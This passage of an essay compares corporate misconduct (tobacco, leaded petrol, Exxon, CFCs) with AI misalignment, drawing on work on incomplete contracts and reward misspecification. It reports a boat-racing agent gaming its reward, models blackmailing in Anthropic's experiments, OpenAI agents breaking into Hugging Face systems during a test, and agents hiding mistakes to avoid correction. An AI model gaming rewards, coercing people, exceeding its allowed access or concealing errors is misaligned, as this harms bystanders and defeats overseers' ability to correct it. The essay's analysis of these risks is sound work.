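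Some of the industry's own studies were poor. Two by the American Tobacco Company found no extra deaths among smokers, but they compared tobacco workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and they didn't record which workers smoked. In 1964 the US Surgeon General's committee dismissed both for "major defects" (*Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*). In the seven studies it relied on, smokers died of lung cancer at about 11 times the rate of non-smokers.

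The six largest cigarette makers still made more than $62 billion in profit in 2015, which according to *Harmful Marketing* was more than Coca-Cola, Disney, FedEx, Google, Starbucks and McDonald's made combined. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) puts deaths from tobacco at over 8 million a year. That is less than $8,000 of profit per death, though the figure is rough, because today's deaths result from decades of smoking and other companies sell cigarettes too.

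In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking. Alcohol worked too, but engines needed far more of it and nobody could patent it. Government health officials warned of a danger to the public in 1922, and Midgley stopped work for a time in 1923 because of lead poisoning. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey founded the Ethyl Corporation to sell the lead additive. That October, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery died of lead poisoning.

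Ethyl suspended sales of its lead additive for petrol in 1925 while a government committee examined drivers and garage workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban but asked for more research. For the next four decades, most of that research came from an industry-funded laboratory run by Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or between two and three points per person on average.

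The evidence that the sellers knew is weaker here than for tobacco. They knew that the additive could kill the workers who handled it, but an official committee had found in their favour, and Kehoe may have believed his own results. The main fault was that the sellers controlled most of the evidence about their product.

The record for oil is unusually precise. James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's management committee on global warming in 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares all 16 temperature projections that the company's scientists are known to have reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures later observed. Between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate, depending on the method of counting. The projected warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in academic and government models of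 the period.

In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote publicly that climate science could not yet support reasonable predictions. In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, although Exxon's own 1982 projection had implied a 1.3°C difference in warming.

Two of the study's three authors have given expert help to lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can check the public documents they used. Four of the 16 projections came from other people's models. The company's scientists also published some of their work in journals, so it wasn't secret in the way Teague's survey was. The documents do show that the company's public statements contradicted its own research. Nobody can say how much of ExxonMobil's income (about $56 billion in 2022) came from the doubt its leaders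 spread, because people would have bought a great deal of oil anyway.

### A price for dirty air

These cases are famous because they are bad, and because the companies' files came out through lawsuits and journalism. We can't tell from them how much damage an ordinary company does. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, tried to measure the damage done by every American industry, though only from air pollution in 2002.

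Their method puts a price on pollution. A computer model calculates where the wind carries the country's emissions and estimates the resulting deaths, illnesses, lost crops and other damage in each county. The model then adds one ton of one pollutant at one source and repeats the calculation. The increase in damage is the price of a ton of that pollutant from that source. If an extra ton of sulphur dioxide from a power station does $3,000 of damage, and the station emits 20,000 tons a year, its damage is counted as $60 million a year. Muller and colleagues did this for six pollutants at 10,000 sources and added up the damage by industry.

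The damage totalled $184 billion, a little under 2 per cent of that year's GDP, which Conversable Economist's *Costs of Air Pollution in the U.S* (2011) puts at about $10.5 trillion. A few industries did most of the harm. Finance, education and most other services did almost none, and damage from manufacturing equalled about 1 per cent of its value added, which is an industry's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. Coal-fired power stations did $53 billion of damage, 2.2 times their value added. Value added covers both wages and profits, so the damage exceeded everything the industry paid its workers and owners.

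Premature deaths make up 94 per cent of the cost of the damage from coal, so the result depends on how the model values them. The standard case values the death of an average worker at $6 million and the death of an old person at less, because old people have fewer years left to live.

| Assumption | Coal's damage divided by its value added |
|---|---|
| Standard case | 2.2 |
| $2 million per worker's death | 0.8 |
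| $10 million per worker's death | 3.6 |
| Fine particles are almost three times as deadly | 4.8 |
| A death counts the same at every age | 5.6 |

The ranking of industries hardly changes from one row to the next. The standard case also leaves out climate change. Muller and colleagues added it for power stations at $27 per ton of carbon, which raised their estimate of coal's damage by $15 billion. That price now looks very low. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency used $190 per ton of carbon dioxide, more than fifteen times as much after adjusting for inflation and units. At that price, climate change would account for most of coal's damage. *Coal is dirty and costly* (Ågren, 2011) reports a Harvard study that followed coal from the mine to the chimney and put its cost at between $175 billion and $523 billion a year.

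Muller and colleagues' figures mean that power stations polluted too much and their customers paid too little. They warn against concluding that the country would be better off without coal power, because value added leaves out how much more than the market price people would have paid for their first few hours of electric light. In states that relied mainly on coal, households paid about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and other people bore another 3.6 cents of damage, counting the climate at the lower price.

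Profit doesn't explain all of the damage. Sewage works, many of which belong to local governments, caused damage worth more than four times their value added. Private cars and vans, which are not run for profit, caused another $37 billion of damage that the $184 billion excludes.

### What innovators don't keep

Nordhaus also produced the best-known figure on the other side, which Andreessen cites. In 2004 he estimated that innovators capture 2.2 per cent of the value of new technology. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) restated this as society paying "a paltry $2.20" for every $100 of benefit, and defenders of markets have described it in those terms since.

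Nordhaus inferred the share from how profits moved when productivity rose. He estimated that innovators keep about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and that this share shrinks by about a fifth each year as rivals catch up. If an invention permanently saves the economy $100 a year, the inventor gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about 75 cents in the eleventh, when customers keep nearly all of the $100. If a dollar next year counts for 9 per cent less than a dollar now, the inventor's share of the total value is 2.2 per cent. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus extended the work to major industries and again found that the share was tiny.

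This is strong evidence that profit-seeking can do a lot of good for people a firm has no interest in helping. However, firms spend heavily on patents, secrecy and takeovers to stop rivals from catching up. The estimate is also an average over decades of American productivity growth, some of which came from public research.

The low share also makes profit a poor guide to what is worth inventing. An inventor who expects 2 per cent of the benefit will drop many projects that would be worth far more to the public than they cost. Inventors also usually pay for none of the harm to outsiders, so an invention that gives its users $100 of benefit and does $150 of damage to bystanders still earns its inventor about $2. Leaded petrol is a rough example. It allowed more powerful and efficient engines, and productivity figures would have included the fuel savings but not the effect on children's brains.

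Profit shows that buyers with money valued a product at more than it cost to make. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who rejects the comparison between corporations and unaligned AI, calls profit a signal that a firm is serving consumers, each "weighted by wealth". The drug eflornithine cures sleeping sickness, a disease of poor people in rural Africa, but its manufacturer stopped making the injectable form in the 1990s because patients couldn't pay. In 2000 the same drug went on sale in the United States as a cream for removing women's facial hair. Production for Africa resumed in 2001 after pressure from Médecins Sans Frontières and the World Health Organization.

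Even for buyers the signal can mislead, since most American smokers say they want to quit.

The commenter partly agrees, because capitalists used slave labour for as long as the law allowed it. On this view, markets amplify whatever values and rights a society already has, so the way to fix a bad result is to pass a better law. But this assumes that firms do not influence lawmaking.

### How long correction took

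Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that companies used in refrigerators and spray cans, are the best case for those who trust regulation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the warning but promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. DuPont then looked for substitutes for other uses but gave up around 1980, when further rules seemed unlikely.

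The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985 revived the negotiations. DuPont supported international limits in 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to honour the old promise. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel organized by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

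The science clearly mattered, but DuPont also had less to lose than most polluters. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it was well placed to make the substitutes, which cost more and would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. The rules, including an international treaty that also bound its foreign competitors, made the safe choice largely the profitable one.

| Product | Clear warning | First binding rule | Stronger rule |
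|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978, US ban in most spray cans (4 years) | 1996, rich countries end nearly all production (22 years) |
| Cigarettes, US | 1954 | 1966, warnings on packets (12 years) | 2009, Food and Drug Administration gains power over cigarettes (55 years) |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1925 | 1973, first limits on lead (48 years) | 1996, ban for road vehicles (71 years) |
| Carbon dioxide, US | 1977 | 2010, standards for new cars (33 years) | No national cap or tax by October 2026 (49 years so far) |

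The delays depend on when one starts counting. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public, but nobody had yet measured the effect. Counted from Patterson's 1965 paper instead, the delays for lead are 8 and 31 years. Companies also aren't responsible for every year in the table. Legislatures are slow, legislators answer to voters who smoke and drive, and in 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining a climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries.

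In these cases, the wait for correction was shortest where the product mattered least to its makers. DuPont did not depend on CFCs, whereas cigarettes were almost the whole business of the tobacco companies and oil is most of ExxonMobil's. Four cases can't establish a rule, but this is the pattern we would expect if firms resist in proportion to what they stand to lose.

The rules on lead worked once they were in place, and the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Sulphur dioxide from American power stations, which caused most of the coal damage that Muller and colleagues measured, fell by more than 90 per cent between 2002 and 2022, partly because of regulation and partly because natural gas became cheap. United Nations scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about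 2040. But late correction can't undo all the harm, since children who lost IQ points from breathing lead in 1970 don't regain them.

### Where resistance stops

AI safety researchers worry most about a system that prevents people from correcting it, as Bostrom expects an advanced AI to do. Some of the companies' behaviour looks like a slower way of preventing correction.

The tobacco companies first tried to control what their overseers believed. *The science of spin* describes the same technique, "manufactured doubt", among makers of asbestos, opioids and the insecticide DDT, and in American football's response to brain injuries. Companies have also changed the rules directly. In the early 1990s, when the Clinton administration proposed a cigarette tax of $2 a pack to help pay for health care, tobacco companies at first opposed any increase. By the summer of 1994 they had accepted a compromise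 of 45 cents, phased in over five years (*Impact of tobacco industry and other corporations*). The whole health bill then failed. *Hiding in the Shadows* reports that Philip Morris, to fight a Massachusetts rule on disclosing ingredients, polled the public to find which other industries would be the most effective allies and worked through trade associations so that the opposition would look local and broad.

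The British company Innospec went furthest. As countries gave up leaded petrol, it bribed officials in Indonesia to keep buying its lead additive and officials in Iraq to make sure a rival's product failed a test. It pleaded guilty in 2010, and two of its former chief executives later went to prison.

That ending illustrates Yudkowsky's point that a company, unlike an AI, has to act through people who can go to prison. But this deterrent is weaker than it sounds. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies swore before Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Prosecutors investigated but charged none of them. Directors who choose a harmful but legal business seldom pay anything themselves.

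Companies also can't keep secrets from their own employees. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, copied thousands of pages of files from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and they reached the press in 1994. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, said on television in 1996 that its chief executive had lied. Both men acted roughly forty years after Hill's committee began work, and most of their colleagues never spoke out, so human conscience may only shorten the delay before a company's wrongdoing is exposed.

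Other firms can be a stronger check when their interests differ. General Motors, which had helped create leaded petrol, sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 it decided to meet new pollution limits with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these, so one of the world's most powerful companies suddenly needed unleaded fuel. Competition didn't provide a similar check on cigarette companies, because they all benefited from doubt about the harms of smoking and jointly paid to promote it.

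Governments can also shut an organization down. A 1998 settlement between 46 American states and the tobacco companies dissolved the research council that had grown out of Hill's committee. The companies accepted this, as refiners had accepted the end of leaded petrol after losing in court. Both industries fought over what the rules would be, but they mostly obeyed when a government was determined, because they depended on its courts to enforce their contracts and protect their property.

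These corrections changed what companies sold but not their pursuit of profit. DuPont and its competitors replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't harm ozone but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments had to amend the Montreal Protocol to phase those down as well.

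## What AI alignment learns from the comparison and where it misleads

Instructions to a company, an employee or a machine may leave something out, as the Montreal Protocol at first left out the climate. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that AI researchers can learn from lawyers and economists, who have studied such gaps in contracts for decades.

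### Why no contract lists everything

Many AI systems learn from a reward function, a rule that scores their behaviour. OpenAI once used the points in a boat-racing video game as the reward, expecting the system to learn to race. Instead it learned to circle around targets that earned points, and it never finished the course.

A complete contract would avoid such surprises by stating what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. In practice nobody writes one. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons for such gaps. People can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, courts can't verify some facts, and the parties may prefer to renegotiate once they know more. Most of these apply to rewards too. Designers overlook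 side effects, and nobody yet knows how to turn some goals into a score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Yet most human contracts work well enough. Suppose an employer pays a woman for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in her way. Her contract doesn't cover vases, but she walks around it. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Courts and customs supply the terms that the woman's contract leaves out, and she knows roughly what those terms are.

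Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that engineers build systems that can predict how a community would judge an act in its context, and that count predicted disapproval against the act, much as people do when they feel guilt. They think writing a community's norms into the robot is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. The right thing to do about the vase depends on the circumstances. The boxes may contain equipment that injured people need urgently, or the patients may believe that breaking this vase will anger the gods.

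Engineers have since made much progress on prediction. A current chatbot can explain why a mover shouldn't break a vase, and when breaking it might be justified. It is harder to make a model act on such judgments. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, some models noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but sent the threat anyway, somewhat like the people in Chiang's corporations who see the harm and continue.

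### Draining what nobody counts

Leaving something out of a reward can do a lot of damage even if everything in the reward is worth having. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent with limited resources and a reward that covers only some of the things people value.

Suppose an AI system divides 12 hours of staff time a day among cleaning, meals and company in a small care home. A day's value to the residents is the hours spent on each multiplied together, so a day without any one of them is worth nothing. Inspectors record cleaning and meals but not company, so the home rewards the system for cleaning hours multiplied by meal hours.

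| Cleaning | Meals | Company | Reward | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 30.25 | 30.25 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

The system's reward rises with every hour it moves from company to cleaning and food. This helps the residents at first, because they had too little of both. Once each activity has four hours, moving more hours harms them, but the reward keeps rising.

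The result requires trade-offs that get worse the further the agent pushes them. If an hour of any activity were always worth the same, the residents' total would be 12 however the system divided the day. The neglected activity also has to be able to fall far enough. If a law guaranteed two hours of company, the system would stop at 5, 5 and 2, and the residents would be better off than at the start. A guarantee of one hour would leave them slightly worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that with trade-offs of this kind, if something outside the reward can fall low enough, the agent will eventually make people worse off, and there is no limit to how much worse. This holds whichever things the designer counts.

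The agent also has to keep optimizing. A weak system that stopped at four hours of each would look like a great success. Many managers seem to settle for a good-enough profit, so their firms may stop near the middle of the table. A system that pursued the same objective to the end could do far more damage. This is one possible answer to Grace's question about why corporations with bad objectives haven't ruined the world.

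Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine ways to prevent the damage. The home could forbid the system from changing anything the reward leaves out. Company would then stay at 8 hours, but the residents would never get beyond 32. In a real case, it would also be hard to protect many things that nobody had written down.

The home could instead keep updating the reward. It would count cleaning and meals while company is plentiful, and start counting company if the system cut it too far. This helps as long as the system doesn't waste resources, changes things slowly compared with how often people check, and doesn't interfere with the updates. If it might waste resources, for example by giving up hours of company to gain a minute of cleaning, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

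Governments correct companies in much the same way, by changing the rules when harm appears, but the last two conditions often fail, as they did with leaded petrol and cigarettes.

Economists had already found a similar problem with human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) argues that many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output because a bonus for one task draws effort away from others. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores had argued that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a teacher who had given her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

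Holmstrom and Milgrom make the point formally with a builder who renovates someone's home. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is, and a careless job is worthless. The builder minds how much he works in total but not which task he works on, so any bonus for speed, however small, makes him put all his effort into speed. The best contract pays a fixed wage, even if he doesn't mind taking financial risks. But this assumes that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it between tasks as the owner asks.

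The theory also explains why companies often tie employees' pay to results less closely than markets do for owners. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit, whereas franchisees, who run their restaurants as their own businesses, kept at least 90 per cent of sales. Franchisees own the future value of the business, so they have a reason to protect it while pursuing today's sales. Nobody in the market owns other people's lungs or the ozone layer in this way, so strong incentives can lead people to damage them.

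Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson to self-driving cars. Rewarding a car for arriving quickly is easy, but rewarding it for letting other drivers merge is hard, so engineers may get better results if they reward speed less than they could. However, an AI system that learns only from rewards has no counterpart to the builder's willing work, because it learns nothing if the reward is constant. Developers can train it less intensively on a flawed score or teach it to imitate people, but they can't give it the equivalent of a fixed wage and ask it to use its judgment.

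### Which problem contains the other

*The Capitalist Alignment Problem* argues that AI alignment is a special case of capitalism's own alignment problem. It begins in the Soviet Union, where windscreen wipers were so scarce that thieves took them from parked cars. The planners could in principle have put human needs first, but they had no way of knowing how many wipers people needed. Prices solve this problem for markets, but they measure how much people will pay for something, which doesn't always match how good it is for them.

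The essay illustrates the difference with OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma promoted by playing down the risk of addiction. Doctors prescribed it, and pharmacies supplied the same patients for years. Consultants at McKinsey proposed that Purdue pay distributors a rebate each time a patient overdosed on pills they had sold. None of this required a conspiracy, because everyone involved could make money from a product that people would pay for. The essay still treats a misaligned market as better than a planned economy in which planners can't work out what to make.

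A reader replied that the essay had put the misalignment in the wrong place. The reader argued that the market did its job of supplying what people want, and that the misalignment was between what people want and what is good for them. If so, better-behaved companies would solve only part of the problem. An AI assistant that did exactly what its users asked could harm them in the same way.

The claim that AI alignment is a special case of the problem with capitalism is too strong, because AI alignment would still be a problem in an economy without profit. A Soviet planner with a powerful AI would still have had to give it an objective, and could have left something out. Taxing companies for every harm they do also wouldn't stop OpenAI's boat from going in circles. Both problems are better seen as examples of delegation under incomplete instructions. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020)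 reports Gillian Hadfield's suggestion that the same principal-agent problem underlies everything from employment to democracy.

### Tools that need someone with something to lose

Recent papers borrow more directly from the law and economics of companies. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, such as directors and lawyers. It cites the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who called AI alignment "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance". *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes a company's task as keeping both its staff and software working for the organization instead of for themselves. It draws on principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom derived from communities that successfully share resources such as fisheries.

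*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose AI agents divert resources from useful work to raise their own scores. This reduces the firm's income, so its investors have a reason to prevent it. They have less reason to prevent harm to other firms, because they don't bear all of the losses. The paper's example is the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Hugging Face therefore bore part of the harm from OpenAI's agents pursuing a proxy.

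*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers whom the law should hold responsible when many copies of one model are acting. If one copy of Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul and another has to book it to Copenhagen, it is hard to predict whether they will cooperate or compete. The paper proposes legal entities called A-corps, through which AI agents would act. An agent that controls an A-corp would give broad powers only to agents whose goals it trusts, but could hire less trustworthy ones for limited tasks in return for a small share of the A-corp's resources. The paper compares this to founders choosing partners who share their vision and paying other people to work for them.

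These proposals are most doubtful where they rely on punishment. Fines and dismissal deter people who want to keep their money and their jobs, so they can influence a corporation through its directors and managers. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that outside penalties "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context". A developer can dismiss an AI agent and start a thousand copies of it the same afternoon, and this might not matter to the agent.

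An A-corp could give AI agents something to lose, but this would influence only agents that care about keeping it. Those agents would also have a reason to resist people who might take it away, for example by hiding their mistakes. Employees hide mistakes too, but the threat of punishment still does some good when their employers can find out. The better an AI agent is at concealment, the less effective that threat becomes.

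Liability can still work on the people who build and deploy AI systems, since they have money and reputations to lose. Other corporate tools don't depend on fear of punishment. A bank that requires two signatures for a large payment has some protection even against a clerk who doesn't mind going to prison. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers should restrict what workers may do on the side most tightly when the quality of their main work is hard to measure, because restrictions can replace rewards. This suggests giving an AI system narrow permissions when nobody can tell how well it is doing its job. But such restrictions work only if the system can't get around them, and OpenAI's agents got out of their test.

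### One word for different things

Yudkowsky objects that the slogan "corporations are superintelligences!" commits what Scott Alexander named the noncentral fallacy, which is putting a thing into a category that it technically fits and then judging it as if it were a typical member. Alexander's best-known example is the argument that Martin Luther King was a criminal. King did break the law, but the usual reasons for disapproving of criminals, such as that they prey on other people, don't apply to him.

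A sufficiently loose definition of superintelligence might include Amazon. But the typical superintelligence in discussions of AI risk could run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and could turn a two-month lead over its rivals into a decisive one. Someone who pictures Amazon this way will overestimate it, while someone who pictures an AI as similar to Amazon will underestimate the AI, expecting it to worry about regulators and have trouble getting its departments to agree. Arbital mentions "reference class tennis", in which each side of a dispute keeps insisting on the comparison that suits it.

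Yudkowsky argues that the comparison is fallacious to the extent that the differences between corporations and AI matter for the question at hand. They matter little for what happens to the hours care home staff spend keeping residents company, because a human manager who earned a bonus for cleaning and meals could cut those hours too, but they matter a great deal for whether anyone could stop the manager. The comparison is therefore much more useful for predicting how objectives go wrong than for predicting whether people will be able to correct them.

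In an August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier asks people to separate AI's technological problems from its economic ones. He counts mixing up facts and falling for simple tricks as technological problems. Who benefits from AI, who pays for its energy and whether its developers take publishers' work without paying are matters of incentives. For example, the same AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the practice's managers could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four.

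Schneier uses Apertus, a language model built by Swiss public institutions, to show that AI can be developed without a commercial motive. The institutions trained it on licensed data, using existing public computers and hydroelectric power, and didn't need to make a profit from it. But licensed data and hydroelectric power don't make a model do what its developers intended, and public institutions also have to choose a training signal.

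Schneier has trouble separating technological problems from social ones. He calls chatbots' flattery of their users a technological problem, but he blames developers for choosing to train models that please people. If he is right, economic incentives affect which technical faults developers fix. The distinction is more useful for comparing remedies. He criticizes proposals to pause AI research for ignoring the social problems behind it, but his own tax and antitrust reforms wouldn't have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. A government might reasonably want both kinds of measure.

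### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Many critics share Chiang's complaint about technologists' priorities and say that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial's call to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences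 in style wouldn't affect the answers.

The headlines about existential risk did what one would expect to people's view of that risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table gives the difference from the control group:

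| Rating of AI's immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the seven differences is negative. It is one of the larger ones, but it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They found no such effect in the larger June experiment. That experiment had no British participants, though, so it doesn't rule out an effect in Britain. Most of the positive differences are too small or uncertain to support the opposite claim, that fear of catastrophe makes people more worried about present harms. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than an existential catastrophe, and more likely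 to do so.

This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. Hoes describes the result modestly in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk performed worst of the themes. They argue that people respond more to nearer harms, such as job loss or damage to their mental health. Messages about existential risk are unlikely to draw attention away from other harms if they have so little effect on the public.

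But critics who worry about distraction often have institutions in mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The ratings in the table let people worry more about everything at once, whereas a research funder with a fixed budget has to spend less on one thing to spend more on another, as the care home does with hours. To find out whether institutions are distracted in this way, researchers would have to track grants, hearings and regulators' staff time over several years. They would also have to allow for work that serves both purposes, since a regulator who can make a company open its models to outside testing can look for bias as well as dangerous capabilities.

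## What changes when AI systems run firms and markets

Robert Miles set aside corporations that hand their work to AI systems when he compared corporations with superintelligent AI. A company made of people can't think faster than its staff, and it needs some of them to carry out its worst plans. A company staffed by AI systems might not have these limits.

### A company with nobody in it

In *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Scott Alexander described where this could lead. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother drives her child to soccer practice in one of the cars. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved gets something else they want from it.

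The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program, and each change raises its profit. An automated investment fund buys the shares. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated firms. If this happens everywhere, the economy can keep building mines, railways and robots and show all the usual signs of growth without benefiting anyone.

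Alexander acknowledges the objection that people are the final customers and investors, but he suggests two ways they could drop out. In one, a firm that makes mining robots accepts steel as payment, and a steelmaker accepts mining robots. The two could keep trading until they had filled the universe with steel and robots. He thinks this could start only by accident, since nobody would pay to set it up. The firms would also need land and electricity, whose owners would probably want something other than mining robots.

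The other possibility is drift, in which small errors add up along a supply chain. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest consumer, and each serves the next slightly badly, the mine may end up doing something no consumer wants. If each layer passed on 99 per cent of what the next one wanted, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, would get through. But a mine that sends the wrong ore loses its customer no matter how many layers there are, so drift should mostly affect things that buyers can't check.

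Alexander worries more about whether regulation would work. Someone could write an app that matches drivers with passengers, takes payment in cryptocurrency and pays anybody who supplies it with computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but the service would keep running. It is harder to imagine a battery factory escaping regulation this way, because it has a fixed location.

He doubted the whole scenario because he expected a superintelligence to emerge from a laboratory before anyone had built an economy around it. One of his readers, Graeme, objected instead that even if machines made almost everyone's work obsolete, the owners of the first AIs would remain, enormously rich and able to say what they wanted.

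### Why owners and rulers needed everyone else

People without shares are in a worse position. The rise in living standards that effective accelerationists cite happened while owners needed workers and customers. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 forum post, calls capitalist society "a sort of collective superintelligence" whose final goal is each person's wish to live well, weighted by how much capital they control. General prosperity is only a means to that goal. The post argues that owners had to keep hiring because machines multiplied what workers could produce but produced nothing without them. Owners no longer need to hire workers for a job once an AI can do all of it.

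Suppose an economy's output is the square root of the product of its capital (land, buildings and power) and its number of workers, who may be people or equally capable robots. There are 100 people, and each earns what one more worker would add to output.

| Robots | Capital | Output | Wage | People's share of output | Output lost if all the people strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% | 100% |
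| 300 | 100 | 200 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 13% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the third row capital is scarce, so wages fall by nine-tenths while output rises tenfold. In the last row capital has grown along with the robots, and people earn as much as they did at the start. But a strike would still cost the owners almost nothing, so workers depend on the owners' goodwill or on the law. Cheap goods would make up for low wages, but they wouldn't restore workers' bargaining power.

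Governments have needed people too, as taxpayers and soldiers. Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men and many women in 1918, after a war that had depended on both. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when men too young to vote were fighting in Vietnam. Governments that fought with drones would have less reason to offer people political rights in return for military service.

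However, being needed has never guaranteed good treatment. Planters needed their slaves. People are treated better when they can withhold something, and slaves legally couldn't. Societies also don't always abandon people whose work they don't need. Rich countries spend around 8 per cent of GDP on public pensions, although pensioners vote and their children work. There is no example of a country where hardly anyone's work was needed.

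The nearest cases are states that live on oil. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on tokens (the units of text that AI models process), argues that such governments have little reason to look after their citizens because they don't depend on their citizens' labour. It goes too far in claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Citizens there receive public jobs and subsidies, but they mainly lack a say in government. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the money into a public fund. Its example supports the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a government that lived on a token tax would also depend less on its citizens, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether they could stop a later government from keeping the money.

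### Economy, culture and state

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) generalised the dependence argument into an account of how humanity could lose control without any AI system seizing it. They think the economy, culture and the state broadly serve people today because people influence them both explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems run on human labour and thought. AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

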